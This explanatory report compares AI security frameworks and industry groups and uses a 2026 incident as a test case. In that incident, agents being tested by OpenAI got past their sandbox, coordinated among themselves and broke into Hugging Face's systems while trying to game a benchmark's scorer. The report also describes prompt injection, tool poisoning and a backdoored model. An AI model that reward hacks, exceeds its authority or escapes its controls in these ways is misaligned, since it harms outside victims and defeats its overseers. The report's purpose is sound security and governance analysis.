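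OASIS didn't mention adding, renaming or removing any of the 15 risks as part of the donation. CoSAI keeps its map in a public repository that records later changes. The MCP paper shows where a list written mainly about models might need more detail to cover agents' tools:

| SAIF risk | Closest threats in CoSAI's MCP paper |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Prompt injection; poisoning of tools, schemas and resources |
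| Insecure integrated component | Typosquatting; ordinary flaws such as command injection |
| Rogue actions | Missing approval checks; overreliance on the model |
| Sensitive data disclosure | Data theft; weak separation between customers |
| Denial of ML service | Using up resources, including by running up the victim's bill |
| No close match | Approval fatigue; shadow servers; agents whose harmful activity looks normal |

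SAIF's prompt injection entry is broad enough to cover several of CoSAI's threats, but CoSAI's extra detail is useful because those threats have different remedies. The broker can avoid many poisoned tool descriptions by connecting only to servers it has vetted, but it can't vet everyone who might send it an email.

The MCP paper's threats without a close match in SAIF have more to do with how a company supervises its agents than with the model. SAIF addresses some of them through controls such as user approval, but doesn't list the failure of those controls as a risk. Most of SAIF's remaining risks concern training or protecting the model itself, which is outside the MCP paper's scope.

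CoSAI's papers also use more roles than Google's two, model creator and model consumer, but the roles differ from paper to paper. The signing paper adds distributors, such as the websites that host models, to producers and consumers. The principles for agents divide accountability among model producers, agent developers, service implementers and "human principals", the people an agent acts for. The shared responsibility framework has eight roles.

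This could confuse a company that wants to use the map. CoSAI has promoted a guide by Omar Santos, the board's co-chair, that has companies assess their risks by role. The broker is a consumer in the signing paper but both an agent developer and a service implementer under the principles, so it would have to work out its role again for each document.

### Who uses CoSAI's work

The best-documented use of a CoSAI recommendation is NVIDIA's model signing. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, using the format CoSAI recommends. But NVIDIA, a premier sponsor of CoSAI, started six months before CoSAI approved its paper, and the format comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), where NVIDIA helped define it. NVIDIA's experience shows that signing is practical on a large scale, but not that CoSAI persuaded anyone to do it.

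There is some evidence that CoSAI has influenced other technical groups' plans, though not yet their working products. OpenSSF says it is working with CoSAI to add information to the signature format, such as the sources of a model's training data. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, a post from Sigstore, which makes signing tools, cites a CoSAI draft as an example of the fuller records Sigstore wants to build.

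The MCP paper has also appeared in *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (Molloy and Wampler, 2025), a guide from the AI Alliance, another industry group. However, Molloy co-wrote the guide, so this is one of CoSAI's own leaders spreading its work.

GitHub gives a rough measure of interest. By late July 2026, 92 users had starred the Risk Map's repository, which is similar to bookmarking it, and 35 had copied it. The repository on agents had 120 stars and 40 copies. These numbers are small for a coalition of more than 40 companies, whose own employees may account for many of the stars and copies. People also copy a repository to suggest changes, so a copy doesn't show that anyone has used the map to protect a system. But many people read papers without visiting GitHub. CoSAI tracks downloads from its resource page and could publish those figures.

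The claims in the press releases are stronger. When Google donated its data, J.R. Rao of IBM, who co-chairs the steering committee, said it would provide "immediate, practical value" to organisations, but the release did not name any organisation that had used the data. CoSAI also reported "standing-room" sessions at the RSAC security conference in 2026. That suggests interest in the subject, but does not show whether attendees followed the advice.

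Nothing in this evidence is a law or formal standard, or shows a company outside the coalition describing how it applied CoSAI's guidance. The signing paper is labeled a "Non-Standards Track Work Product", so OASIS's patent rules don't apply to it. Most of the papers are less than a year old, and companies often don't disclose which guides they use. Documented adoption is thin, so the broker should judge CoSAI's advice on its merits rather than assume the rest of the industry already follows it.

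## The Open Secure AI Alliance and MOSAIC

Two more groups formed in 2026 to work on AI security across companies. MOSAIC, which began in April, tries to make existing guidance consistent. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA announced on 27 July, shares tools for defending AI systems and campaigns for models that anyone can download.

### The alliance's aims and members

NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* says members will use open technologies to fix and disclose vulnerabilities, and build shared defences for agents. Much of this work concerns the *harness*, the software around a model that lets it use tools and take actions.

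So far the alliance's output is mostly software that members brought with them. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists dozens of contributions. Amazon offers Cedar, a language for writing rules about what an agent may do. The insurance broker might use it to limit what its assistant can send. Uber has published parts of a system it runs on more than 200,000 agent sessions a day to reconstruct an agent's steps from prompt to outcome. With something similar, the broker could trace the theft of its client list back to the stranger's email. Other contributions are older than the alliance, such as the CodeGuard rules, which Cisco gave to CoSAI in February.

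The alliance launched with nearly 40 companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*. Amazon and Visa joined on 4 August, when the total passed 120, and a later version of NVIDIA's announcement names 122 partners. They include four of the five main framework publishers (Microsoft, Amazon, Databricks and Snowflake), but not Google.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were also absent from the first list, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA launches 'Open Secure AI Alliance' initiative to improve cyber defense*. None of the four appears on the longer list either, although all have joined CoSAI. Infosecurity Magazine could not establish why Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had stayed out. These three do support other work at the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. In March, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million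 for open-source security from seven donors, including all three.

NVIDIA handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, as The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* reported. The Linux Foundation had been a partner since the launch, and the alliance builds on Akrites, a programme the foundation announced in June. Akrites gives open-source projects a shared team for responding to security incidents and a single process for disclosing flaws.

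The foundation describes its governance as neutral. According to THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026), it sees its role as giving competitors a place to work on shared infrastructure. It does favor open models, and on the day of the launch it published a post titled *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI*.

### The argument for open models

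The maker of an *open-weight* model publishes its weights, so that anyone can download the model and run it. Customers can use a closed model only through a service that its maker or a cloud provider controls. NVIDIA's argument for open models has three steps:

1. Defenders need AI systems that they can inspect, adapt and run on their own computers.
2. Closed models don't allow this, and their filters can block defenders in an emergency, as they did when Hugging Face was under attack in July 2026.
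3. Open models therefore improve security, and governments shouldn't impose blanket restrictions on them.

The first step combines running a system with inspecting it. Running it has clear benefits. For example, a broker investigating the theft of its client list wouldn't have to send the remaining files to another company, though it would need suitable hardware and someone to operate it.

The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* compares open models to open-source software, which it says earned its place by being "observable". The comparison works better for harnesses than for models. An engineer can read an open harness's code and see when it requires human approval, but reading a model's weights won't reveal a hidden backdoor. Having the weights does allow more thorough testing.

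The evidence for the second step is a single case. Commercial models refused Hugging Face's requests for help because their filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. The case shows that the problem exists, but not how common it is. Sellers of closed models could also reduce the problem by giving verified defenders a version with fewer filters, but defenders would have to arrange this before an attack and would still depend on the seller's permission.

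Open models can help attackers too, so the conclusion doesn't follow from the first two steps alone. Gene Moody of the security company Action1 told Infosecurity Magazine that once a model runs in isolation, its safety controls become "just another layer of software", which people can change or remove. A criminal would benefit, as Hugging Face did, from a model that no outside company could switch off or restrict.

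NVIDIA accepts that people can misuse open models and weaken their safeguards, but argues that closed systems also carry these risks and that secret weights don't stop determined attackers. Even if that is true, it doesn't make the risks equal, because the maker of an open model can't recall the copies as the seller of a closed one can close a criminal's account or improve its filters.

NVIDIA wants companies to pair openness with strong safeguards, rules against misuse, evaluation and fast repairs. It also cites work by the AI company Cognition as evidence that further training can reduce the risks in models derived from open ones. This helps a company that wants a safer model, but an attacker with the weights could train the model to be more dangerous.

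Moody also pointed out that thousands of open models already exist, which helps NVIDIA's case. A government can't withdraw them, so a restriction would mainly affect future models. The disagreement is therefore about whether more capable open models would help defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face's experience is some evidence that open models help defenders, but NVIDIA gives no comparable evidence about how much attackers would gain.

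This question was already political when the alliance launched. The Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models, according to Engadget. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones* reported that three days before the launch, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had published an open letter, signed by about 25 companies, arguing that open-weight models are essential to US leadership in AI. A ban could have denied Hugging Face the model it used. Open models from other countries, such as those of the French company Mistral, would still have been available, but Hugging Face's experience doesn't show whether they would have worked as well.

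### Sharing what went wrong

The alliance's main proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a system for reporting security incidents that involve AI. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presented the draft on 4 August. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat led the drafting.

Members would report cases in which an AI system got into someone else's system without permission or breached confidential information. They would also report an agent that kept probing a live system after its operator suspected it had no authorisation, and some near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) and Cybersecurity Dive describe these deadlines:

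| Deadline | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tell the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Report on the repairs |

If the broker were a member, it would have to report the theft of its client list. It would keep the stranger's email, the assistant's tool calls and a record of the assistant's permissions. If an employee had noticed the outside address and stopped the message, the broker might have had a near miss to report.

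Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". Microsoft's 2019 taxonomy began by asking whether there was an attacker, which an engineer may not know for weeks. A SAFE member could report first and work out the cause later. The rule would also cover an agent that accidentally sent confidential files to the wrong person, and an agent that attacked a real company because it mistook the target for a simulation.

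SAFE would look for failures that recur across reports and recommend controls, perhaps with tests and detection rules that other companies could reuse. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, expects near misses to be the most valuable reports. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, he said an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news, although other companies may be running similar agents. Ordinary vulnerability reports don't suit these cases because there is often no patch to issue.

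Under the draft, SAFE would have independent governance, so that no single vendor or part of the industry controls its findings. Otherwise, a company that sells models could play down a failure in its own product or emphasise one in a competitor's. Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers".

The rules would apply equally to open and closed models, but that principle will be hard to satisfy because the alliance doesn't currently include OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models broke into other companies' systems during tests.

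SAFE is modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential, voluntary reports. Justin Boitano of NVIDIA compared an agent's harness to a flight recorder. NASA doesn't compete with the airlines, but SAFE's members would send reports to a body that their competitors help run.

Members would also have no formal legal protection for what they disclosed. A company that promptly reported a serious failure could give evidence to people who might sue it. Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. NVIDIA helped write the proposal, and a company risks much less by showing interest in a draft than by reporting its own failure.

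SAFE doesn't appear to have started. After the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation in September, its website still listed the proposal as a request for comments.

### MOSAIC and the problem of too many definitions

These guides use different names for the same attack, such as Microsoft's "model stealing" and Google's "model reverse engineering", and divide responsibility in different ways.

MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination) is meant to reduce this confusion. It began on 21 April 2026 at an invitation-only meeting that OWASP's AI Exchange project organised with the SANS Institute. The SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) names the other founding participants as NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), the Center for Internet Security (CIS), CoSAI and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML).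 MOSAIC counts eight founders because it lists two OWASP projects separately.

SANS says that conflicting guidance leads to incidents, and cites its finding that 27% of organisations had breaches linked to gaps in their teams' skills. But a team can lack skills even when all the guidance agrees. Common definitions are still worth having, because people shouldn't have to translate between documents before using them.

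The founders agreed to coordinate through GitHub, avoid extra committees and remain independent. The Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026) said working groups would start work immediately, first simplifying terms and aligning existing guidance. But MOSAIC can't require members to change their wording. Google and Microsoft take part only through CoSAI.

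The most useful result so far is a test version of a shared taxonomy on OpenCRE, an open-source platform that links terms and controls across standards. The OWASP AI Exchange introduced it when MOSAIC was formed, so it isn't really a product of the collaboration. The broker can use links like these to see that two names mean the same attack. They help less when two publishers disagree about where one category ends and another begins, as with prompt injection and insecure plugins.

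MOSAIC's *Roadmap* listed the shared definitions as still in progress and set 1 August 2026 as the date for a final charter. Agreement on what "risk" means would be a modest achievement, but MOSAIC has not yet announced it. OWASP's *MOSAIC* repository explains the project and how to contribute, but lists no published releases.

### How the three groups differ

| | CoSAI | Open Secure AI Alliance | MOSAIC |
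|---|---|---|---|
| Began | July 2024 | July 2026 | April 2026 |
| Sponsor or host | OASIS Open, with dues from member companies | NVIDIA at first; the Linux Foundation since September 2026 | OWASP AI Exchange, with SANS as co-host of the founding meeting |
| Participants | More than 40 organisations, mostly technology companies | More than 120 organisations, mostly technology companies | Bodies that write security guidance, including a US government agency |
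| Main output | Papers and the Risk Map | Members' open-source tools; the SAFE draft | A test version of a shared taxonomy; definitions in progress |
| Position on open models | Not part of its stated mission | Calls them essential to cyber defence | Not part of its stated purpose |

Eight of CoSAI's 14 launch sponsors, including NVIDIA, Microsoft and Amazon, are also on the alliance's longer member list. A company can support both without contradiction, since CoSAI's advice on limiting an agent's permissions applies to open and closed models alike. The broker can look to CoSAI for written advice and to the alliance for free software, though someone at the broker would have to install and maintain it.

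### Rules before governments act

John Strand, who owns the security company Black Hills Information Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that many new AI security initiatives are trying to set industry standards before governments step in. He left open whether the initiatives would be enough. Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the software company Exabeam, wanted agreed rules on who is liable when an agent exceeds its authority. SAFE focuses on learning instead of blame or enforcement.

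The alliance wants to influence governments. It invites members to help shape guidance for regulators, and NVIDIA used the launch to argue against blanket restrictions on open models. But Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* notes that the European Union has already taken the lead and is affecting how companies release new models.

The Linux Foundation says SAFE would respect existing legal and regulatory obligations, and the alliance is open to government partners. This doesn't fully answer Strand, because a company can obey every current law while trying to prevent a new one. Jeremiah Fowler, a researcher at Strand's company, offers a better answer. He welcomed SAFE and argued that developing guidance now is better than adding defences after incidents. Voluntary reports could also give legislators evidence they lack, if SAFE published enough of what it learned.

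Strand's criticism applies least to MOSAIC, which includes NIST and says it isn't writing another framework. Its organiser, Rob van der Veer, also co-edits the security standard for the EU's AI Act, which is already law.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are not in the alliance, want to launch their own standards body for AI safety, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. MOSAIC might then have to reconcile another set of definitions.

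## The 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a test of the frameworks

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to. Most of the frameworks deal with attackers who target an AI system, or with agents that cause trouble for the company using them. In this case the agents were the attackers, and they broke into the systems of a company that was not using them.

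OpenAI described the attack in a technical report on 26 August. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents got onto the internet despite OpenAI's controls and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on its production systems, reached some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents' activity came from a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

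OpenAI also let outside reviewers study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had impossible tasks, because ExploitGym's developers had accidentally included flaws that nobody could exploit in the required way.

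Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main aim was probably to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Early reports, including Fortune (2026) in July, had said the agents were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. The agents could already produce correct answers, but in their messages they assumed that the scorer would reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. As far as the reviewers could tell, OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

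The reviewers took no payment and had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. But they relied heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They also write that they made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging other developers from inviting reviewers. The number of agents is probably more reliable than the motive, which depends on interpreting what the agents wrote.

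### Intentional or unintentional?

In Microsoft's 2019 taxonomy, a failure is intentional if an active adversary causes it by trying to subvert the system. Whether the July attack counts as intentional depends on which system the analyst is considering.

If it is OpenAI's model, nobody attacked it, so the failure is unintentional. The best match is reward hacking, because the agents wanted a passing score, not a real solution. The entry for side effects fits less well, because it would suit a robot that knocks over a vase while crossing a room, whereas the agents chose Hugging Face as a target.

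If the system in question is Hugging Face's, the same event looks intentional. The agents used other people's login credentials and exploited software flaws, as a human intruder might. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", but Microsoft's definition doesn't require an adversary to want to cause damage. Someone who copies a lender's credit-risk model, for example, may not care what happens to the lender. The agents were pursuing a goal, and Wijk and colleagues found that some joined the attack even though they noted in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

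The definition refers to an adversary and "her goals", so Microsoft was presumably thinking of a person, but the agents could easily count as Hugging Face's adversary. The attack would then be unintentional for the developer and intentional for the victim, as when the cleaning robot broke into a neighbour's computer. Such cases fit poorly in a taxonomy that gives each failure one label.

The label also affects what an engineer would record, because the question about access rules applies only to intentional failures. An engineer who classified the case as reward hacking would have no field for recording that the agents entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, the most important fact from the company's point of view.

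OpenAI ran into a similar problem. It writes that new kinds of agent behaviour "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. The activity was one of several warning signs before the attack, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some and failed to act on others. Better categories might not have changed the advice to let the run continue, since the staff could see that something was wrong but underestimated how serious it was.

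Microsoft's taxonomy for agents classifies harm, mostly without regard to intent. Under it, the attack was a security failure because Hugging Face lost confidential data. The 2025 scenario in which an agent dismissed an employee on its own initiative was also a security failure. An agent that breaks into another company to pass a test exceeds its authority in much the same way, but with worse consequences.

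The seven failure modes that Microsoft added in June 2026, a month before the attack, are less helpful. Six of them start with something hostile or compromised, such as a malicious plugin. In the seventh, an agent reveals details of its own design.

Goal hijacking is the closest match of the seven, at least for the agents that joined late. OpenAI says messages from other agents caused some of them to depart from their goals, which resembles prompt injection. But the agents sending the messages were trying to pass the same kind of test, and no outsider had taken control of them. A tester who worked through the new entries would mostly be looking for an attacker, and might never test what a group of agents does when left alone with impossible tasks.

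### Who should have prevented it?

Microsoft addresses its advice on agents to the people who build, operate and defend them. OpenAI was doing all three, so it couldn't have passed the work to another company. But Microsoft makes some tests mandatory only for agents that touch "production data or external surfaces". OpenAI had designed its own test to keep agents away from outside systems, so a team could reasonably have assumed that Microsoft's requirement didn't apply.

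Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) is harder to apply to a developer that runs its own model. Its definition of rogue actions covers unintended actions "whether accidental or malicious", which clearly includes the attack. Google's explanations of the accidental and malicious kinds fit less well. Nobody had manipulated the model, and although the agents did misjudge the scorer, a planning mistake doesn't account for the cheating, because they would have cheated sooner if they had judged it correctly.

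The larger difficulty is that Google makes only model consumers responsible for preventing rogue actions. OpenAI was testing a research model that it had trained itself, and there was no product, so on a literal reading nobody in this case had that responsibility.

Google could count OpenAI as a consumer from the moment it connected the model to tools, which would lead to the right result but stretch the definition. Google's general advice that every company should test for every risk isn't enough, because OpenAI was already testing its model for dangerous abilities, and the attack happened during the test. A creator therefore needs to limit what an agent can do before there is any product or customer. This is a stronger reason to change Google's label to "both" than the example of the message sent to the wrong Mike.

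People also disagree about the word "rogue". Evoke Security's *Rogue Agents* quotes Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey, who said an agent that had cheated on a task had "not gone rogue", because it had done what somebody asked. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, called it "definitely rogue" because the result was clearly unintended. Hobbhahn's use is closer to Google's. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that such language suits AI companies because it makes agents seem independent and obscures human responsibility. Google's entry is open to that criticism as long as it leaves out the people who trained the model.

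CoSAI inherited rogue actions from Google's list but has been replacing the two roles with more specific ones. It hasn't finished the change. As of June 2026, CoSAI's *Coalition for Secure AI Risk Map* introduced seven roles, while one passage about controls still referred to model creators and consumers. Applied to the July attack, the eight roles in CoSAI's shared responsibility framework would divide the work roughly like this:

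| CoSAI role | A relevant duty | Who held the role |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Check the model's security and safety | OpenAI |
| Agent platform provider | Keep agents inside a sandbox and control their tools | OpenAI |
| Model serving | Run models in isolated environments | OpenAI |
| AI platform provider | Secure the infrastructure | OpenAI |
| Application developer | Add security controls to the application | OpenAI, if the test counts as an application |
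| AI system governance | Plan for incidents and assign accountability | OpenAI |
| AI system user | Report anything unusual | OpenAI's researchers |
| Data provider | Check the quality of the data, including test data | ExploitGym's developers |

CoSAI therefore assigns OpenAI the duties that Google's label leaves unassigned. Its rule of one accountable party per activity adds little here if a "party" is a company, because OpenAI would be accountable for almost every activity, but the rule is more useful if a party can be a team. OpenAI now plans to specify which of its teams must respond to an incident like this one and who can stop a test, and CoSAI's list would be a reasonable place to start.

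Only the last row clearly points to a party other than OpenAI. Better checks by ExploitGym's developers might have removed the impossible tasks, which were one cause of the cheating. OpenAI would still have needed controls that worked when a task was faulty. OpenAI has belonged to CoSAI since its launch, but CoSAI approved the responsibility framework only on 26 May, about six weeks before the attack, so the case is weak evidence of whether the guidance works when a company follows it.

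### The company without a role

Hugging Face doesn't appear in the table. It is an AI company and would be a platform provider to someone who ran a model on its service. OpenAI was even one of its customers. But Hugging Face had no part in training, testing or running the agents that attacked it, so in relation to them it was neither a model creator nor a model consumer.

The agents also used an account at another company, which OpenAI doesn't name, to store files for the attack. They had found the account holder's credentials exposed online. In addition, they took over an application that a customer of the hosting company Modal was running. Modal said its own platform was not compromised.

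The insurance broker could be in the same position. If an employee had left a password in a public file, OpenAI's agents could have used the broker's account during the attack, even if the broker had never bought an AI product. Under Google's definitions, the broker would have no role and so no risks to look up.

CoSAI's map is meant to show who owns each control and who is affected by each risk, but CoSAI chooses both from the same list of eight roles. The role closest to Hugging Face's position is the AI system user, but Hugging Face wasn't using OpenAI's agents. CoSAI matches its roles to those in ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard that defines AI terms. The standard includes an "AI subject" role for people and organisations affected by an AI system, but CoSAI doesn't match any of its own roles to it.

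Google and CoSAI assign duties by role, and none of these duties falls on an uninvolved outsider. This is partly sensible, because Hugging Face couldn't have supervised a test it didn't know about, though it could still fix flaws in its own systems, as any company should. OpenAI's report advises organisations in every industry to prepare for groups of agents that attack together, and CoSAI has a workstream for defenders. An outsider can use this advice, but it would also benefit from a role with entitlements, such as a prompt warning and a contact at the developer.

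The July attack shows that the categories leave somebody out, but not why. Vendors may have written for the customers who read their guides, failed to foresee an attack like this, or preferred not to draw attention to harm their own models could do to strangers. The problem was already somewhat familiar, since Trend Micro, a security company and CoSAI sponsor, noted in 2024 that OWASP's list of AI risks didn't deal with whether an attack was intentional. Trend Micro sells protection against such attacks, so its interest may be partly commercial.

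### Telling the victim

Hugging Face learned of the break-in before OpenAI did, and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was safe. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents might be responsible and told Hugging Face that day. OpenAI (2026) made the connection public on 21 July.

A rule requiring immediate notice would have made little difference at that stage, because OpenAI didn't know earlier that it had anything to report. It might have mattered in May, by which time agents in a different training run had used exposed Hugging Face credentials to write to the site, and an OpenAI team had noticed agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this activity to the July break-in. But if it had traced the activity at the time and warned Hugging Face, both companies would have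 had a reason to look more closely.

CoSAI's sample incident response playbooks, published in 2025, include telling the people affected, which could cover an outsider. In its responsibility framework, CoSAI also expects platform providers to notify others of incidents, but it lists this alongside uptime guarantees and service agreements, so the notice seems to be mainly for customers. Neither document is binding.

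The Microsoft, Google and CoSAI categories tested here all predate the attack. The clearest changes since then are in companies' plans for responding to incidents. OpenAI is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that departs from what the developer intended) to its existing response plan. The procedure will specify who decides whether to stop a test and who coordinates notices to affected parties "where appropriate".

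The Open Secure AI Alliance's draft SAFE rules, which came out two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, are stricter. A member would have to warn the victim as soon as possible, whatever the intent. This would address Hugging Face's problem most directly, but the rules are only a proposal and OpenAI isn't in the alliance.

At the end of August, *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (IANS, 2026) reported that experts at IANS, a security consultancy, still did not know which standards and controls the industry should adopt. For now, unless a law or contract requires notification, outsiders have to rely on the developer to detect the attack and decide that a warning is appropriate.

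## Which threats vendor frameworks include and leave out

The attack on Hugging Face exposed the same gap in several frameworks, whose roles did not include an uninvolved victim. Finding out whether other gaps follow a pattern requires comparing the frameworks on the same threats. This section compares their *emphasis*, meaning the threats each framework lists, the people it casts as attackers, the people it expects to act, and the remedies it names.

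Microsoft, Google and Databricks all list model extraction as a threat, but they differ on the response. Microsoft's 2019 taxonomy, by Siva Kumar and colleagues, describes the attacker as an ordinary customer and leaves the remedies to a separate Microsoft guide. Google makes model consumers responsible for addressing the threat and names only one control, managing access to the application. Databricks, which calls it model theft, recommends 13 controls, including single sign-on, encryption and audit logs. Most of these keep outsiders away from the model. But Databricks points out that an attacker may only need to make legitimate queries, and the limits on queries would help most against such a customer.

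### Why the length of a list says little

Databricks lists 97 risks, Microsoft's 2019 taxonomy lists 17, and Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) lists 15, but Databricks does not necessarily cover six times as much as Google.

Part of the difference is how finely each company divides a threat. Google has one entry for data poisoning. Databricks has at least five in version 2.0 of its framework, which supplied 62 of the current risks: untrustworthy raw data, compromised outside datasets, poisoning of the training set, false labels, and poisoning of the data used to evaluate a model. Databricks also lists three titles twice, including "Model inversion", at different stages of a model's life.

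Databricks also counts missing precautions as risks. Thirteen of its 62 risk titles begin with "Lack of", such as "Lack of incident response". Google treats incident response as a control, so it does not include it in its count of risks.

Databricks listed many threats in version 2.0 of its framework but put evasion attacks and other adversarial examples out of scope, calling them "nascent". These attacks were already well known. Siva Kumar and colleagues had made altered inputs the first entry in their taxonomy more than five years earlier, and Google also has an entry for them. Databricks mentions adversarial examples elsewhere as a way to make a model break out of its environment, but it has no entry for attacks such as altering an X-ray or putting stickers on a stop sign so that a model misclassifies it.

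The number of remedies is no better as a measure. Databricks gives 14 controls for prompt injection. It says it ranks the controls for each risk by priority, but it lists them in numerical order under every risk, so the order probably reflects the numbering of the whole framework more than each control's importance against prompt injection. Single sign-on comes first, and AI guardrails, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, come twelfth. Single sign-on would do nothing about the stranger's email to the insurance broker, because the assistant reads it for an employee who has already logged in.

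### Seven threats compared

The table compares the frameworks on seven threats. *Present* means the publisher gives the threat an entry or addresses it directly. *Partial* means the publisher covers only part of the threat or mentions it under another heading. *Absent* means the publisher does not cover or mention it.

| Threat | Microsoft 2019 | Microsoft agents 2.0 | Google SAIF and CoSAI Risk Map | Databricks | AWS | OWASP LLM list | NIST taxonomy |
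|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious provider | Present | Partial | Partial | Present | – | Partial | Partial |
| Provider's use of customer data | Partial | Absent | Present | Partial | Present | Partial | Absent |
| Theft or imitation of the provider's model | Present | Absent | Present | Present | Partial | Partial | Present |
| Unlicensed training data | Absent | Absent | Present | Present | – | Partial | Absent |
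| Harmful agent action without an attacker | Present | Present | Present | Present | Partial | Present | Absent |
| Outage of, or dependence on, one provider | Absent | Present | Partial | Partial | Present | Partial | Partial |
| Harm to outsiders | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

The column for Microsoft's agents combines the 27 failure modes of 2025 with the seven Microsoft added in 2026. Google and CoSAI share a column because CoSAI's map began as Google's list, and the ratings don't include CoSAI's later changes. The AWS column covers its two scoping matrices and the accompanying advice. These sort uses and controls instead of listing threats, so a threat's absence from them would mean little, and a dash marks where the table gives no rating.

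The last two columns are for comparison. One is the 2025 edition of OWASP's list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The other is the 2025 edition of a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards agency. Accidents and licence problems are outside the taxonomy's scope because they aren't attacks.

"Outsiders" here means people and organisations that neither supply nor use the AI system. Every column gets a partial rating because every publisher covers leaks of personal data, which can hurt people such as the broker's clients. Google also covers the possibility that a user gets a model to infer private facts about somebody else, or that a criminal has a model write a phishing email to a particular target. Bryan and colleagues list "impact outside intended environment" as a possible effect of a failure, but not as a failure mode. No vendor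 has an entry for an agent that attacks an uninvolved company on its own initiative.

Google and Databricks each have four "present" and three "partial" ratings, although one list is more than six times as long as the other. This result depends on which threats the table covers. It covers threats in which the provider has something at stake, and a table about passwords and logging would probably favour Databricks.

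The ratings are also one reader's judgement, and a second reader would change some of them. For example, Google's rating for a malicious provider could reasonably be "absent" instead of "partial". Counting every partial rating as absent would reduce Google's coverage from seven rows to four.

Differences in date and purpose explain some of the gaps. Microsoft published its first taxonomy in 2019, before companies were widely selling chatbots trained on text from across the internet, so its omission of unlicensed training data is unsurprising. Bryan and colleagues deliberately left out failures that agents inherit from their models, unless agents add something new, which is probably why their list doesn't include model theft.

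A company may also cover a threat in another document. Google's product guide describes a way for customers to refuse its engineers access to their files, which defends against the provider's own staff, but the SAIF column doesn't include it. An "absent" in the table therefore means only that the threat is missing from that document.

### The malicious provider

Suppose the broker hires a small company to train a model that flags suspicious claims. The company's owner plans to commit insurance fraud, so he trains the model to approve any claim that contains a certain phrase. The model does well in the broker's tests because none of the test claims contains the phrase.

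Siva Kumar and colleagues describe this attack in their entry on backdoors and call the attacker a "malicious ML provider". The broker could learn from the entry that it should be suspicious of the supplier.

Databricks also describes this threat, under "Trojaned model". It warns that a "malicious third party handling the training process" could deliver a model that misclassifies chosen inputs, and compares using public models to running unknown programs. Its suggested defences include scanning models for malicious code, running them in isolation and restricting their outgoing connections. These work well against a model file that contains data-stealing code. They probably wouldn't catch the owner's trick, because the phrase works through the model's weights and needs no malicious code or outside connection.

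Databricks' "third party" could in principle include Databricks itself, which sells tools for training models. But the remedies depend on the customer being able to trust the platform that runs the scanning and isolation.

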